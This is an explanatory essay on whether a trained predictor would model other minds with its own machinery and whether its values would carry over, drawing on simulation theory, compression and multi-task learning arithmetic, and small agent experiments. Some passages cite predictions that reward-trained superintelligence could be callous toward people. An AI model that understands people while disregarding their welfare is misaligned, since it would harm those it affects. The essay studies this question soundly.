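# Would a trained predictor model other minds with its own machinery, and would its values come along?

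## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Empathy by default is the hypothesis that an artificial system could come to care about other minds without anyone having designed it to. A system that has to predict people or other AI systems may already have machinery for tracking its own situation and choosing its own actions. Reusing that machinery to model them could take fewer resources than developing something separate. If the machinery includes whatever makes some situations good and others bad for the system, those values might carry over to others' situations. The system would then treat an injury to somebody else, at least slightly, as an injury to itself.

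In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), the AI-safety researcher Nate Soares argued that wanting other beings, however alien, to get what they want is a human value, and that an AI will have it only if people work out how to instill it. If empathy arises by default, ordinary training partly instills this value without anyone designing it to. Otherwise, an AI could understand people extremely well and not care at all what happens to them.

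Barlassina and Gordon (2017), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, trace the idea of modeling other minds with one's own to what David Hume and Adam Smith wrote about sympathy in the eighteenth century. They date its modern form, simulation theory, to two 1986 articles by the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal, who proposed that people predict one another largely by running their own minds on the other person's circumstances. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Sympathetic Minds*, argued that an AI would have other ways of predicting minds and would not need this one. The fullest case that empathy arises by default is Millidge's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), an essay that draws on neuroscience and proposes that value learned from one's own experience spreads to the similar experiences of others. Steven Byrnes, who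 researches the safety of brain-like AI, objected in the comments under that essay that further learning would quickly remove whatever had spread, and later expanded the objection into *Against empathy-by-default* (2024).

### The working parts

A predictor is a system whose training reduces its error in forecasting what it will observe next. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word is a small predictor. A large language model, after the first stage of its training, is a much larger one that forecasts the next fragment of text across much of what people have written.

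A predictor's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each internal unit affects the others. A large network has many billions of them. In each step of training, the system makes a forecast, and the training procedure measures the error and moves every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The procedure uses only the size and slope of the error, so any arrangement of weights that forecasts well can survive training, including arrangements no engineer would have thought of.

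A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a network encodes a situation or a concept. It is roughly like the state a driver enters on seeing a red light, a stop sign or an officer's raised hand, which is much the same for all three even though they look different. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotions inside Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions and recorded its internal activity on those stories. They then averaged the activity for each emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions. These patterns respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, when a user mentions having taken Tylenol and only the dose changes from one message to the next, the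 pattern for fear strengthens as the dose becomes dangerous.

Parameter sharing means using the same learned weights for more than one task or subject. It is a form of compression, which shortens information by using a regularity in it. For example, "every Tuesday until June" can replace a list of dates. With minds, the regularity is that pain is much the same whoever has it, so one concept of pain could apply to oneself and to everybody else.

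A system that acts also needs to estimate which situations are good for it, since it can't have tried them all. The learned value model supplies this estimate. It is trained on a sample of situations and the rewards that followed, and it predicts the value of new situations from their representations. Similarly, someone who has eaten in many restaurants can guess which dishes they'll like on an unfamiliar menu.

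Valence is the positive or negative value attached to a state that steers behaviour. For example, the smell of sour milk has negative valence, so people pour the milk out. The term doesn't imply felt experience. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, valence is the main axis along which the emotion patterns differ, with fear and panic at one end and joy and optimism at the other. These patterns also affect the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and ranked the activities by Elo score, the rating used for chess players. Strengthening the "blissful" pattern while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and strengthening the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303. So a trained predictor can contain something that deserves to be called valence. This experiment can't settle whether it is value *for the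 model* or the model's knowledge of what the character it plays would like.

### Predicting and being moved

"Empathy" can mean the ability to work out what someone else feels or will do, or the ability to let that count in one's own choices. Much of the disagreement about empathy by default comes from confusing the two. A chess player who imagines sitting in the opponent's chair to guess the next move is only predicting. Barlassina and Gordon, who give this example, add that "empathy" in this sense doesn't imply sympathy or benevolence. Byrnes describes a woman who is very good at imagining herself in someone else's position and uses the skill to capture and torture them.

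The labels in the literature clash. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, a study of whether small networks develop shared patterns for self and other, keeps to the psychologists' pair of cognitive and affective empathy. Others cut the word differently:

| Writer | Predicting what another feels or does | Being moved by it |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | empathy | sympathy |
| Millidge | mentalizing | neural resonance, prosocial motivation |
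| Byrnes | empathetic simulation | empathy |
| Wyrick | cognitive empathy | affective empathy |

Yudkowsky's "empathy" is thus the very thing that Byrnes takes care to exclude from the word.

Being moved can also mean different things. An article from the Association for Psychological Science, *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, describes researchers who find "empathy" misleading and prefer narrower terms, such as "vicarious affect" (catching another person's emotion) and "sympathy/compassion" (concern for the person and a wish to relieve the suffering). Catching the emotion doesn't guarantee the concern. Wyrick notes that someone overwhelmed by another's pain may act to reduce their own discomfort instead of helping, and leaving the room is usually the easiest way to do that.

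*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) shows the separation in simple simulated agents that learn by trial and error to keep their internal condition within healthy bounds, and that can share food. Perceiving a partner's need did not by itself lead them to share. They shared reliably only when their internal states were coupled, so that a partner's deficit became partly their own. Agents with both perception and coupling shared most sensitively. Knowing about the need therefore improved the help, but the motive came from the coupling, which was part of the experimental design.

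*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) puts the motive into a single number, λ. Each possible action has one score for its outcome for the agent, $G_{\text{self}}$, and another for its outcome for the other party, $G_{\text{other}}$, and the agent chooses by the mixture

$$G = (1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{self}} + \lambda\,G_{\text{other}}$$

At λ = 0 the agent ignores the other's outcomes, and at λ = 1 it ignores its own. If the two scores have separate weights, the weight on the other's score can also be negative, which makes the agent spiteful because it counts the other's loss as a gain. Since a different module makes the predictions, a spiteful agent can model others as accurately as a kind one.

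### The five claims

Laid out in order, the argument for empathy by default runs as follows.

1. Predicting other agents lowers a predictor's error.
2. A system that has self-machinery, meaning the representations and computations by which it tracks its own states and chooses its own actions, can predict others more cheaply by reusing it.
3. Training arrives at the cheaper solution.
4. The reused parts include evaluative ones, so that value learned from the system's own states attaches to the similar states of others.
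5. The resulting concern for others lasts.

The conclusion depends on every claim, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true. Someone who thinks each claim is 80% likely, given that the earlier ones are true, should think the conclusion is about 33% likely.

Hardly anyone disputes that predicting agents is useful. Much of what a language model predicts is how people behave in text, and as Sofroniew and colleagues point out, a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one. Millidge makes the more general point that tracking people's mental states allows predictions that a simple stimulus-and-response model of them would miss. The benefit depends on the environment, though. A tide forecaster has no agents to model, and a traffic forecaster may do well enough with average flows.

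It is less clear whether reusing its own machinery is the most efficient way for a predictor to model other minds. Millidge reckoned that keeping separate versions of every concept for self and others would at least double the storage and data required. But a system could also avoid this duplication by learning one general model of agents and treating itself as an instance of it.

Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, built a small system that reuses one agent's networks to model another agent. They trained the first agent to collect food on a 15-by-15 grid, then used its networks as the starting point for an observer. From observation alone, the observer had to work out what a second agent, trained to walk to the lower-left edge, was doing. A penalty kept the observer's weights close to the food collector's, and a randomly moving decoy made the task harder. Over five runs,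 the observer learned to imitate the edge walker far better than a random walk would, and came close to the edge walker's own performance. This is evidence that reuse can work on a toy problem, but the paper reports no comparison with an observer that starts from scratch, so it doesn't show how much reuse helps, if at all.

A solution that saves capacity also matters only if training reaches it. Wyrick calls the pressure towards shared patterns "Neural Economy", but notes that a network with far more capacity than its task requires can memorise individual cases instead. This complicates an argument about the largest AI systems, which have a lot of capacity but also a lot to learn.

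The claim about evaluative parts takes the argument from predicting other agents to being motivated by what happens to them. This step requires value spillover, the assignment of value learned from one's own states to the similar states of others. In the grid experiment, the observer inherited the food collector's estimates of which situations are worth reaching, and had to shift them to imitate the edge walker. The inherited values served as a poor first guess about the edge walker's goals. Nothing in the set-up gave the observer a stake in the edge walker's success. Kuhn and colleagues describe the task as purely epistemic, and they leave for later work a joint policy, a rule for acting that would combine the system's aims with those of the agents around it. Reusing the evaluative parts can therefore produce concern only if their output also affects what the system itself chooses.

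Millidge concedes that some minds would never make this step. His example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans by maximising expected utility and can look up the utility of any situation directly. It would model everyone around it very well but have no empathy, because empathy, in his account, is a by-product of guessing the value of a new situation from its resemblance to old ones, which AIXI never has to do.

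However, in *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes holds that a desire persists only while it matches a real pattern in the reward a system receives, and that learning otherwise removes it. If a system expected to benefit from someone else's dinner and never did, it would stop expecting to.

An AI might therefore need to predict people, learn through ordinary training to do so with its own machinery because that takes fewer resources, and still not care what happens to them. Or it might have some concern for them for a while and then lose it. Byrnes holds a similar view. He accepts that simulating other people happens by default, but denies that lasting concern comes with it.

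Byrnes does not expect every AI to be callous, though. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, he predicts callousness in systems that learn by pursuing reward, unless their designers find a way to prevent it. He exempts systems that get their abilities from imitating people, because the people they imitate are mostly not callous. A language model that answers a grieving user warmly may therefore have learned to do so from warm writers. If so, its warmth is not evidence that value has spread from its own states to anyone else's.

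## How much one model of self and other saves

Millidge estimates that separate concepts for self and others would at least double the storage and training data, but he gives this estimate in a single sentence of *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* and doesn't derive it.

Keeping separate models of self and other would duplicate at most the part of a world model that deals with agents. The system needs only one copy of what it knows about gravity, furniture and spelling either way. If a tenth of its knowledge is about what agents do and feel, a second copy of that tenth makes the whole model 10% larger, which could still be a lot of storage. Sharing one model would save less of that storage the more the system has to add to its model of itself to make it fit somebody else.

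### The cost in bits

Description length puts a number on this. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the basic rule, which is to prefer the hypothesis $H$ that minimises

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

Here $L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, and $L(D \mid H)$ is the number needed to describe the data given the hypothesis. A 10,000-bit sequence of 0001 repeated has a very short description, because a one-line program can print it. For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the shortest program that prints the results is almost certainly about as long as the sequence itself.

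Most data fall between these extremes. Grünwald's main example is fitting a curve to scattered points. A straight line takes few bits to describe, but listing its large errors takes many. A curve with enough bends to hit every point leaves no errors, but it takes many bits to describe and usually predicts new points badly. The total number of bits for the curve and its errors is smallest for a fairly simple curve that fits fairly well.

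When a system forecasts with probabilities, $L(D \mid H)$ is the sum of $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to each event that happened. An event the system thought 50% likely adds one bit, and an event it thought 12.5% likely adds three. Forecast error and model size are therefore both measured in bits, so we can calculate how much accuracy is worth giving up for a smaller model.

Let $C_{\text{self}}$ be the length of a model of the system itself and $C_{\text{other}}$ the length of a model of someone else, built from nothing. Let $t$ be the length of the agent tag, which keeps track of whose state is whose, and $d$ the length of the corrections for how the other differs. The two arrangements then cost

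$$\text{separate: } C_{\text{self}} + C_{\text{other}} \qquad\qquad \text{shared: } C_{\text{self}} + t + d$$

Sharing gives the shorter model whenever $t + d < C_{\text{other}}$. Suppose each separate model takes 10 million bits, so the pair takes 20 million. If the tag and corrections together take 2 million, the shared model takes 12 million and saves 8 million, which is a large saving but less than the half that Millidge's figure implies. When the two models are the same size, separate models take exactly twice as many bits only if the tag and corrections take none, so "twice" is the maximum saving, not the minimum.

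A commenter on Millidge's essay describes the same arrangement, expecting a system to reuse its own world model for other agents "with small corrections on top" unless it has huge amounts of data and computing power. The commenter adds that this applies to the world model but not to the learned value model.

Besides labelling a state as one's own or somebody else's, $t$ has to include the rules for what follows from the difference. A kitchen robot that sees a hand on a hot stove should expect an alarm from its own sensors if the hand is its own, and a shout if the hand is the cook's. Even with these rules included, the tag is probably one of the most worthwhile things a shared model can contain, because a system that confuses itself with the cook will make bad forecasts about both. The arithmetic that favours sharing the concept of pain therefore also applies to keeping a reliable record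 of who is in pain.

### What counts as short

The comparison depends on how one measures a model's length. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another. For any two general-purpose programming languages, though, the lengths of the shortest programs that print a given sequence differ by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the sequence is. The choice of language can therefore decide the result when there is little data, but it stops mattering when there is enough.

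*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) applies the two-part rule to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The same freedom arises there, because the length of a network depends on a prior over its weights, an assumption made in advance about which weights are likely. The paper proves that universal codes exist, which no other code can beat by more than a constant on any dataset. But such a proof doesn't guarantee that the constant is below 8 megabits.

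How much a shared model of self and other saves depends on the code used to describe the network. If the code uses 16 bits for every weight, and engineers fix the number of weights before training, then a network with one shared model has exactly the same description length as a network with two separate models. If the code instead has an instruction for "repeat the block above", an exact second copy of the self-model adds almost nothing to the description, though it fills as many weights as the first. A modified copy adds only a description of what changed. Millidge's doubling is a claim about the number of weights filled, and it matters to a system only if weights are scarce or if something in training favours using fewer of them.

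### How more data changes the balance

The 12-megabit model may also predict less well. Suppose that its corrections are slightly too coarse, so that it loses an average of 0.01 bit per prediction compared with separate models. This could mean an error of one full bit in every hundredth prediction, when the other person does something the system wouldn't have done. The 8 megabits saved are then used up after

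$$\frac{8{,}000{,}000 \text{ bits}}{0.01 \text{ bit per prediction}} = 800 \text{ million predictions}$$

Large language models make trillions of predictions in training, so 800 million is comparatively few. By this arithmetic, more detail becomes more worthwhile as data accumulate, though real training may not follow it.

However, it doesn't favour two separate models, because the system could keep the shared model and add better corrections. If one more megabit of corrections removes the whole error, it will have saved a megabit after 100 million predictions. The table gives the total description length of each arrangement in megabits, excluding the errors common to all three.

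| Predictions | Separate models | Shared, coarse corrections | Shared, finer corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 20 | 12.5 | 13 |
| 100 million | 20 | 13 | 13 |
| 800 million | 20 | 20 | 13 |
| 10 billion | 20 | 112 | 13 |

The coarse version is the best choice only while data are scarce. After that, the finer version is best at every scale. Separate models are never the best choice here. They would be if the differences took 10 megabits to list, but then there would be little to share.

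So with abundant data, a finer distinction between self and other saves bits wherever the two really differ, and only there. If injury makes both the system and the cook withdraw a hand, two unrelated concepts of injury predict nothing that one concept doesn't, so the second wastes bits however many predictions the system makes. If the cook likes salt and the system has no use for it, a correction about salt will eventually save more bits than it takes up. The same is true of the tag. If it takes up 100,000 bits and prevents 0.01 bit of error per prediction, it will have saved that many bits after 10 million predictions, long before most of the finer corrections save as many as they take up.

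### How many examples sharing saves

Millidge's claim about training data belongs to the theory of multi-task learning, which covers systems that learn several related tasks together. Here the tasks are predicting oneself and predicting others.

Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, analysed a network whose lower layers compute a set of features for every task, while each task has a small output layer of its own. Handwriting is a good example, because a routine that straightens and centres a character helps with recognising every letter. For a fixed accuracy, Baxter proved that the number of examples needed of each task is at most on the order of

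$$k + \frac{W}{n}$$

where $k$ is the number of features, $W$ is the number of weights in the layers that compute them, and $n$ is the number of tasks. More generally the bound has the form $a + b/n$. The $a$ is what a task would need if somebody supplied the right features, and $b$ is the cost of learning the features, which the tasks divide among themselves.

With two tasks, separate learning takes $2a + 2b$ examples and joint learning takes $2a + b$. If $a$ is 1,000 and $b$ is 9,000, separate learning needs 20,000 examples and joint learning needs 11,000, so separate learning needs about 1.8 times as many. If $a$ and $b$ are both 5,000, the totals are 20,000 and 15,000, and separate learning needs only a third more. As with storage, separate learning needs at most twice as much, and it would reach that limit only if the system had nothing to learn about either agent in particular.

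A predictor of people also usually has more than one person to predict. Suppose there are 100 other people, each a separate task, with $a$ at 1,000 and $b$ at 9,000. If the system pools all of them but learns about itself separately, it needs 109,000 examples for them and 10,000 for itself. If it adds itself to the pool, it needs 110,000 in total. Learning about itself separately therefore takes about 8% more data, not 100% more. Almost all of the saving from pooling itself with the others goes to the self-model, which gets its features from what the system has learned about everyone else. Leaving itself out would hardly worsen its predictions of other people. This makes it doubtful that the shared part would be machinery for modelling the self.

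These figures show how the bound scales and are not predictions. Baxter assumes that the tasks come from one environment, that the weights are bounded, and that the system sees equally many examples of each task. The bound also covers only how well performance on the training examples carries over to new ones. If no common set of features suits both the system and the people around it, the system will predict at least one of them badly, however many examples it sees.

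Baxter proved a nearly matching lower bound for networks of simple on-off units, so the $a + b/n$ pattern isn't just the product of a loose proof. But the gap between the upper and lower bounds is much wider than a factor of two, so the theory can show that each of a hundred related tasks needs far fewer examples than one task alone would, but not that each of two tasks needs half as many.

Depending on the sizes of $a$ and $b$, pooling in Baxter's bound divides the number of examples needed per task by anywhere from 1 to $n$. *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015) makes the conditions more precise by bounding the error instead of the number of examples. With $n$ tasks and $m$ examples of each, the error from not yet knowing the shared features typically falls as $1/\sqrt{nm}$, while the error from not knowing the particular task falls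 as $1/\sqrt{m}$. More tasks therefore reduce only the first error, so watching other people can help a system learn what people have in common but not how one particular cook takes her coffee.

Maurer and colleagues also worked out when sharing doesn't help. In their linear case, with very many tasks, the ratio of the error bound for joint learning to the usual bound for separate learning is about $\sqrt{K/D}$, where $K$ is the number of shared features and $D$ is the number of dimensions in the raw data. With 5 features and 50 dimensions, the ratio is about 0.32. When $K$ is close to $D$, the ratio is close to 1 and sharing gains almost nothing. The ratio is probably low for modelling minds from video or text, since a few facts about what someone wants and believes can explain a great deal of raw observation.

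The simulations used 50-dimensional data and between 5 and 150 tasks. In one variant, the tasks shared 5 features but the learner could represent only 2. It performed much worse, but learning the tasks together still beat learning them separately in the same range of conditions.

Their guarantees require many tasks, however. They estimate that a safe number is well above $K^2D$, which is 200 for 2 features and 50 dimensions. *Learning from Similar Linear Representations* (2023), which allows the features to differ slightly from task to task, similarly requires the number of tasks to be well above the square of the number of shared dimensions before pooling improves on the single-task rate. The strong results therefore apply when there are many tasks, and modeling the self would be only one of them. The conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so a pair of tasks could also benefit.

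### When pooled examples start to mislead

The examples also have to be alike enough to pool. Duan and Wang (2022), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, begin with a case simple enough to solve by hand. There are several quantities to estimate, each from noisy measurements with a standard deviation of 1. Take two such quantities, with $m$ measurements of each, and suppose that each true value lies a distance $\delta$ from the midpoint between them. The average squared errors are

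$$\text{separate: } \frac{1}{m} \qquad\qquad \text{pooled: } \frac{1}{2m} + \delta^2$$

Pooling halves the error due to noise but adds $\delta^2$, which no amount of data removes. Pooling is therefore better only when $m$ is below $1/(2\delta^2)$. That limit is 50 measurements of each quantity if $\delta$ is 0.1, and 5,000 if $\delta$ is 0.01. As with the loss of 0.01 bit per prediction, a small fixed error is negligible at first but eventually outweighs any fixed saving.

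Duan and Wang's method doesn't require choosing between pooling and separation in advance. It gives each task its own estimate and adds a penalty that pulls the estimates towards a common centre, less strongly as measurements accumulate. When the estimates are close enough, the method merges them completely. Up to logarithmic factors, its error is about as small as that of the better of the two approaches, even though the method isn't given the size of $\delta$. So a learner can treat others as copies of itself while it knows little about them, then learn the differences as evidence comes in.

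### Computation at the moment of prediction

Using one model for both self and other saves storage and training data, but very little of the computation needed each time the model is used. The shared weights are stored only once, but the system still has to run them once for itself and once for the other agent. That takes as many operations as running two separate networks of the same size.

Reuse can even greatly increase the computation that prediction takes, as it did in the system Raileanu, Denton and colleagues built for *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In one of their games, two agents collect coins of three colours on an 8-by-8 grid. Each agent has a goal colour that the other can't see. The agents share a reward, which rises with the coins they collect in either goal colour and falls with those in the third, so each agent benefits from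 working out its partner's goal colour.

Each agent has a single network that takes a position and a goal and produces an action. The agent chooses its own move by entering its own position and goal. It infers its partner's goal by running the same network from the partner's position with a guessed goal. It then compares the network's action with the one the partner just took, and repeatedly adjusts the guess to reduce the mismatch.

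The agent normally makes ten such adjustments for every step of the game, each with one forward and one backward pass through the network. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward one, so each step takes the equivalent of roughly 30 forward passes. Raileanu and colleagues compared their agent with one that had a second network of the same design just for predicting the partner. That second network needed only one forward pass per prediction, so reusing a single network took about thirty times as much computation to model the partner, though it roughly halved the number of weights stored.

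The agent that reused its own network earned more in the coin game than the one with a separate network, and more than agents that built no separate model of their partner. Sharing may not explain the advantage, because the reusing agent also inferred an explicit goal for its partner and used it to choose its own moves, while the agent with a separate network only learned to predict the partner's next action. A fairer test would have both agents infer and use the partner's goal, but let only one of them share weights.

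Later systems have mostly taken the opposite approach. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Raileanu's method assumes every agent is pursuing one of a fixed list of goals, and that such a list isn't available in many settings. Their system has four networks dedicated to modelling opponents, which learn to predict an opponent's next action, what the opponent currently sees, the future state of the game, and the system's own future rewards. Another component learns how much weight to give each network in a given game.

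This design uses a lot of storage but needs no search when it acts. It can also leave out most of the opponent's mind. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues note that in rock-paper-scissors the opponent's next move is nearly all that matters, whereas in chess it is more useful to anticipate later positions. Someone who reuses their whole decision process to predict an opponent works out many things they will never need. The design matched or beat the best existing methods in games that included a simplified poker and a football scenario with six opponents. Because people designed it, it isn't evidence of what training would produce by itself, but it shows that a good model of others doesn't have to be built from a model of oneself.

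### When the other is less like the self

All three economies get worse as the other agent becomes less similar, but in different ways.

| | Very similar | Somewhat different | Very different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Saves almost a whole model | Each correction reduces the saving | Saves nothing, because the corrections are as long as a new model |
| Training data | Examples of one agent count almost fully for the other | Pooling helps at first and later misleads, unless the system learns the differences | Examples hardly count, and pooling them does harm |
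| Computation | No saving over a separate model of the same size | Extra work to infer goals and adjust for them | More work still, and no right answer if the system can't represent the other's goals |

Sharing one model of self and other should never take much more storage than keeping two, because a system can always stop correcting its self-model to fit the other mind and write a separate model instead. But a system that keeps pooling training data about self and other can do worse than one that never pooled it.

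*When More Data Doesn't Help* (Hanneke and Xu, 2026) uses a transfer exponent, $\rho$, to measure how much examples of one task help with another. Roughly, $m$ examples of the first task are worth $m^{1/\rho}$ examples of the second. If $\rho$ is 1, they count in full. If it is 2, then 10,000 examples of one's own behaviour are worth about 100 of somebody else's, and if it is 4, about 10. The exponent can differ by direction, so a system might learn a lot about itself from watching people but little about people from watching itself.

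A learner would benefit from knowing in advance which people are similar enough to learn from. Hanneke and Xu prove that a learner can't always discover this from the data, however many examples it has of each task, and even if the same rule is best for every task. A learner that knew which sources were good could do better than any learner that had to find out. But their proof needs the number of tasks to grow exponentially with the number of examples of each. At 30 examples per person, this would be on the order of ten trillion people, so the result limits what can be guaranteed but probably doesn't make it hard in practice to tell similar people from dissimilar ones.

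An AI system may differ more from the people it predicts than they differ from one another. Another commenter under Millidge's essay worried that AI systems will have none of our physiology or evolutionary history, which would give them a reason to use separate circuits for humans and for themselves. Millidge replied that this depends on how a system conceives of itself, which in turn depends on how its training data portray AI and how people train it.

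The saving can also differ from concept to concept. Suppose that a model of a human takes 10 megabits, of which 6 are about beliefs, plans and obstacles and 4 are about hunger, tiredness and pain. An AI system with a 10-megabit model of itself might have counterparts for everything in the 6 megabits, and need only 1 megabit of tag and corrections to apply them to people. If it has never been hungry, tired or hurt, it has to learn the other 4 from scratch. The total is then 15 megabits, instead of 20 for two separate models, but the saving comes entirely from beliefs, plans and obstacles, and not from the hunger and pain that an empathetic system would have to care about.

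## Self-machinery or a general model of agents

One model of self and other usually takes fewer bits than two, but this saving doesn't determine what the shared model represents. A kitchen robot could start with a model of itself and add corrections for the cook, start with a model of the cook and add corrections for itself, or learn what robots and cooks have in common and keep a short list of particulars for each. All three save about the same amount if the lists of differences are about equally long. But empathy by default requires the robot to start with itself, because the value that might spread to the cook is value the robot has learned from its own states.

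### Three ways to predict a cook

Suppose the cook leaves the salt on a shelf and goes out, and the robot moves it to a drawer. When the cook comes back for the salt, the robot has to predict where the cook will reach.

A robot that reuses its self-machinery can do this in four steps. It disconnects its decision process from its motors so that it can reach a decision without moving its arm. It replaces its own beliefs and goals with its best guess at the cook's: the salt is on the shelf, and the soup needs some. It runs the decision process, which settles on reaching for the shelf. It then uses this decision as its forecast of what the cook will do and restores its own beliefs and goals. If it didn't replace its beliefs, it would expect the cook to go straight to the drawer.

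A robot with a general agent model has learned how agents in general act on what they have seen and what they want. It enters a short description of the cook and what the cook has seen, and gets a forecast. To predict itself, it enters a description of itself. If the model only makes forecasts and another part of the robot moves the arm, the robot doesn't have to disconnect anything.

A robot with a separate model of the cook has learned, from watching, that this cook reaches for things where they last were. The model contains nothing about robots and would be little help in predicting what the plumber will do.

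To find out which design a robot has, we could change its own decision process, say by giving it a strong preference for its left hand, without letting it watch the cook any further. If the robot reuses that process to predict the cook, it will start to expect the cook to be more left-handed. If it has a separate model, its predictions will stay the same. If it has a general model of agents, its predictions will change only if the new preference affected the part of the model that applies to every agent.

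The same difference matters for empathy. A robot that reuses its self-machinery predicts what the cook will do by running its own evaluations on the cook's inputs. A robot with a general agent model treats "bad for this agent" as a fact about whichever agent it is modeling, so it can know what is bad for the cook without caring, as a vet can know what is bad for a tick.

### The debate about people

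Philosophers have been arguing since the 1980s about which of these designs people have. Robert Gordon's 1986 account is close to the robot's four steps. In a passage quoted in Stich and Nichols's *Folk Psychology* (1992), Gordon describes a decision-making system that is partly disconnected from its natural inputs and takes in suppositions and images instead. The system then "makes up its mind", but its decision serves as a prediction of what the other person will do. Gordon adds a "principle of least pretending", by which people adjust for differences only when something in the other's behaviour doesn't fit.

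Jane Heal reached a similar view in the same year and called the process "replication". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she applies it mainly to rationally linked states, such as beliefs, desires and actions, and thinks theory accounts for the rest. She also thinks we can know without experiments that simulation plays a substantial role. Alvin Goldman, who gave the theory its most comprehensive treatment in *Simulating Minds* (2006), regards it as a hypothesis for cognitive science to test.

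Simulation theorists disagree about what counts as a simulation. Goldman's 2006 definition requires one mental state to resemble another and, in doing so, to perform one of its functions. Susan Hurley replied that what matters is reuse of the same mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her point with Rosanna, a "super-reasoner" who uses her detailed knowledge of vision to work out what Lisa sees when she looks at a yellow banana. Rosanna's mental image resembles what Lisa sees, but Rosanna hasn't used her own visual system to produce it. Goldman's counterexample to Hurley was someone who pictures the Golden Gate Bridge while Lisa looks at her banana, and so reuses a visual system without simulating Lisa. Several philosophers therefore require both resemblance and reuse. By that standard, similar internal patterns for self and other in an AI system wouldn't show that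 it reuses its self-machinery, because a general agent model would produce them too.

Stich and Nichols defend the rival view, that people predict one another with a tacit theory. They count any stored information about how people behave as a theory, including information in the connection strengths of a neural network. A general agent model and a separate model would therefore both be theories. They compare using a theory to calculating how a new plane will fly from aerodynamics. Using one's own machinery is like putting a model of the plane in a wind tunnel and watching.

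Daniel Dennett objected that simulation is a form of theorizing. In his example, which the encyclopedia entry *Simulation Theory* recounts, someone pretends to be a suspension bridge in the wind. What they imagine happening depends on how much they know about the physics of bridges. Stich and Nichols make the same point about imaginary planes, but they accept that people are a special case, because everyone has a human decision-making system of their own to experiment on.

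Stich and Nichols credit Jerry Fodor with pointing out that the decision-making system might itself apply a stored theory of how to decide, in which case anyone who simulates is also using a theory. They answer that simulation theory is correct if the knowledge that predicts other people is in the system that makes one's own decisions, and that their own view is correct if that knowledge is somewhere else. This criterion also works well for telling self-machinery from a general agent model, except in a system that uses a general agent model to make its own decisions.

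### The argument from simplicity

Gordon is an early source for the claim that reuse is economical. He argued that simulation is the simpler hypothesis because a theory of how people think would largely repeat the rules that our own thinking already follows. For example, a theory that predicts what somebody will do about a lost credit card needs principles that connect what they believe, what they want to avoid and what they could do. Someone who asks what they would do themselves doesn't need to store these principles separately.

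Stich and Nichols reply that this argument considers only half of what prediction requires. Any way of predicting people needs a database about how they behave and a control mechanism that applies it to the case at hand. A simulator doesn't need a separate database, because it can reuse the decision-making system it already has. But it also has to take that system off-line, feed it pretend beliefs and read its output as a forecast, and making all of this work smoothly is hard. A theorist has to build the database but needs little extra control machinery, since the mind already needs a way to apply what it knows about falling cups and rolling balls. Stich and Nichols admit that this comparison is rough, and they don't think either side can gain much from simplicity until there are working models to compare.

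They also have evidence that people don't always simulate. In one experiment, people bought lottery tickets for a dollar and the seller later tried to buy them back. Buyers who had been given a ticket asked for $1.96 on average, and those who had picked their own asked for $8.67. When Stich described the experiment to large undergraduate classes, almost nobody predicted the difference. If the students had run their own decision processes on the two cases, their forecasts should have shown the difference, whether or not they knew about it. Students relying on a theory that left out this effect would fail to predict it. However, imagining a ticket may not put the decision process in the same state as holding one, and several philosophers have questioned whether such results count against simulation.

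An experiment by Heinz Wimmer and colleagues is harder to explain away. Two children saw that a box contained only chocolate nuts, and the experimenter told them that one item from it was now in a bag. Four-year-olds inferred what was in the bag, but most of them denied that the other child knew, even though that child had the same information. Their own machinery had produced the right answer, but they didn't use it to work out what the other child knew. So a mind can have machinery much like another person's and still predict that person in another way. Many philosophers and psychologists now think that people simulate in some contexts and use theory in others.

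### Systems built to reuse themselves

Small working models now exist. Raileanu and colleagues built an agent that infers a partner's goal by running its own network from the partner's position, which is close to what Gordon described. In the coin game, an agent that used a separate network to predict its partner got the next move right about half the time, but it collected as many coins of the colour that lost points as of its partner's colour. They also tried a competitive game in which two agents need some of the same scarce ingredients and only one can finish its recipe. The agent that reused its own network won about 75–80% of its games, including those against the agent with a separate network.

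Its lead was much smaller in a third game, where one agent has to stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other walks through to a goal. An agent that has only walked to goals can't use itself as a model for a partner who is heading for a switch. It first had to learn both roles, and it usually took longer to work out its partner's goal. What a system has done itself can therefore limit reuse. These games also favoured reuse, because both players had the same actions and the same kinds of goal.

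*EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the other agent likes the same things as the observer. In its example, someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice sees a person enjoying liquorice. By imagining that the liquorice is chocolate, the observer can understand how much the person is enjoying it.

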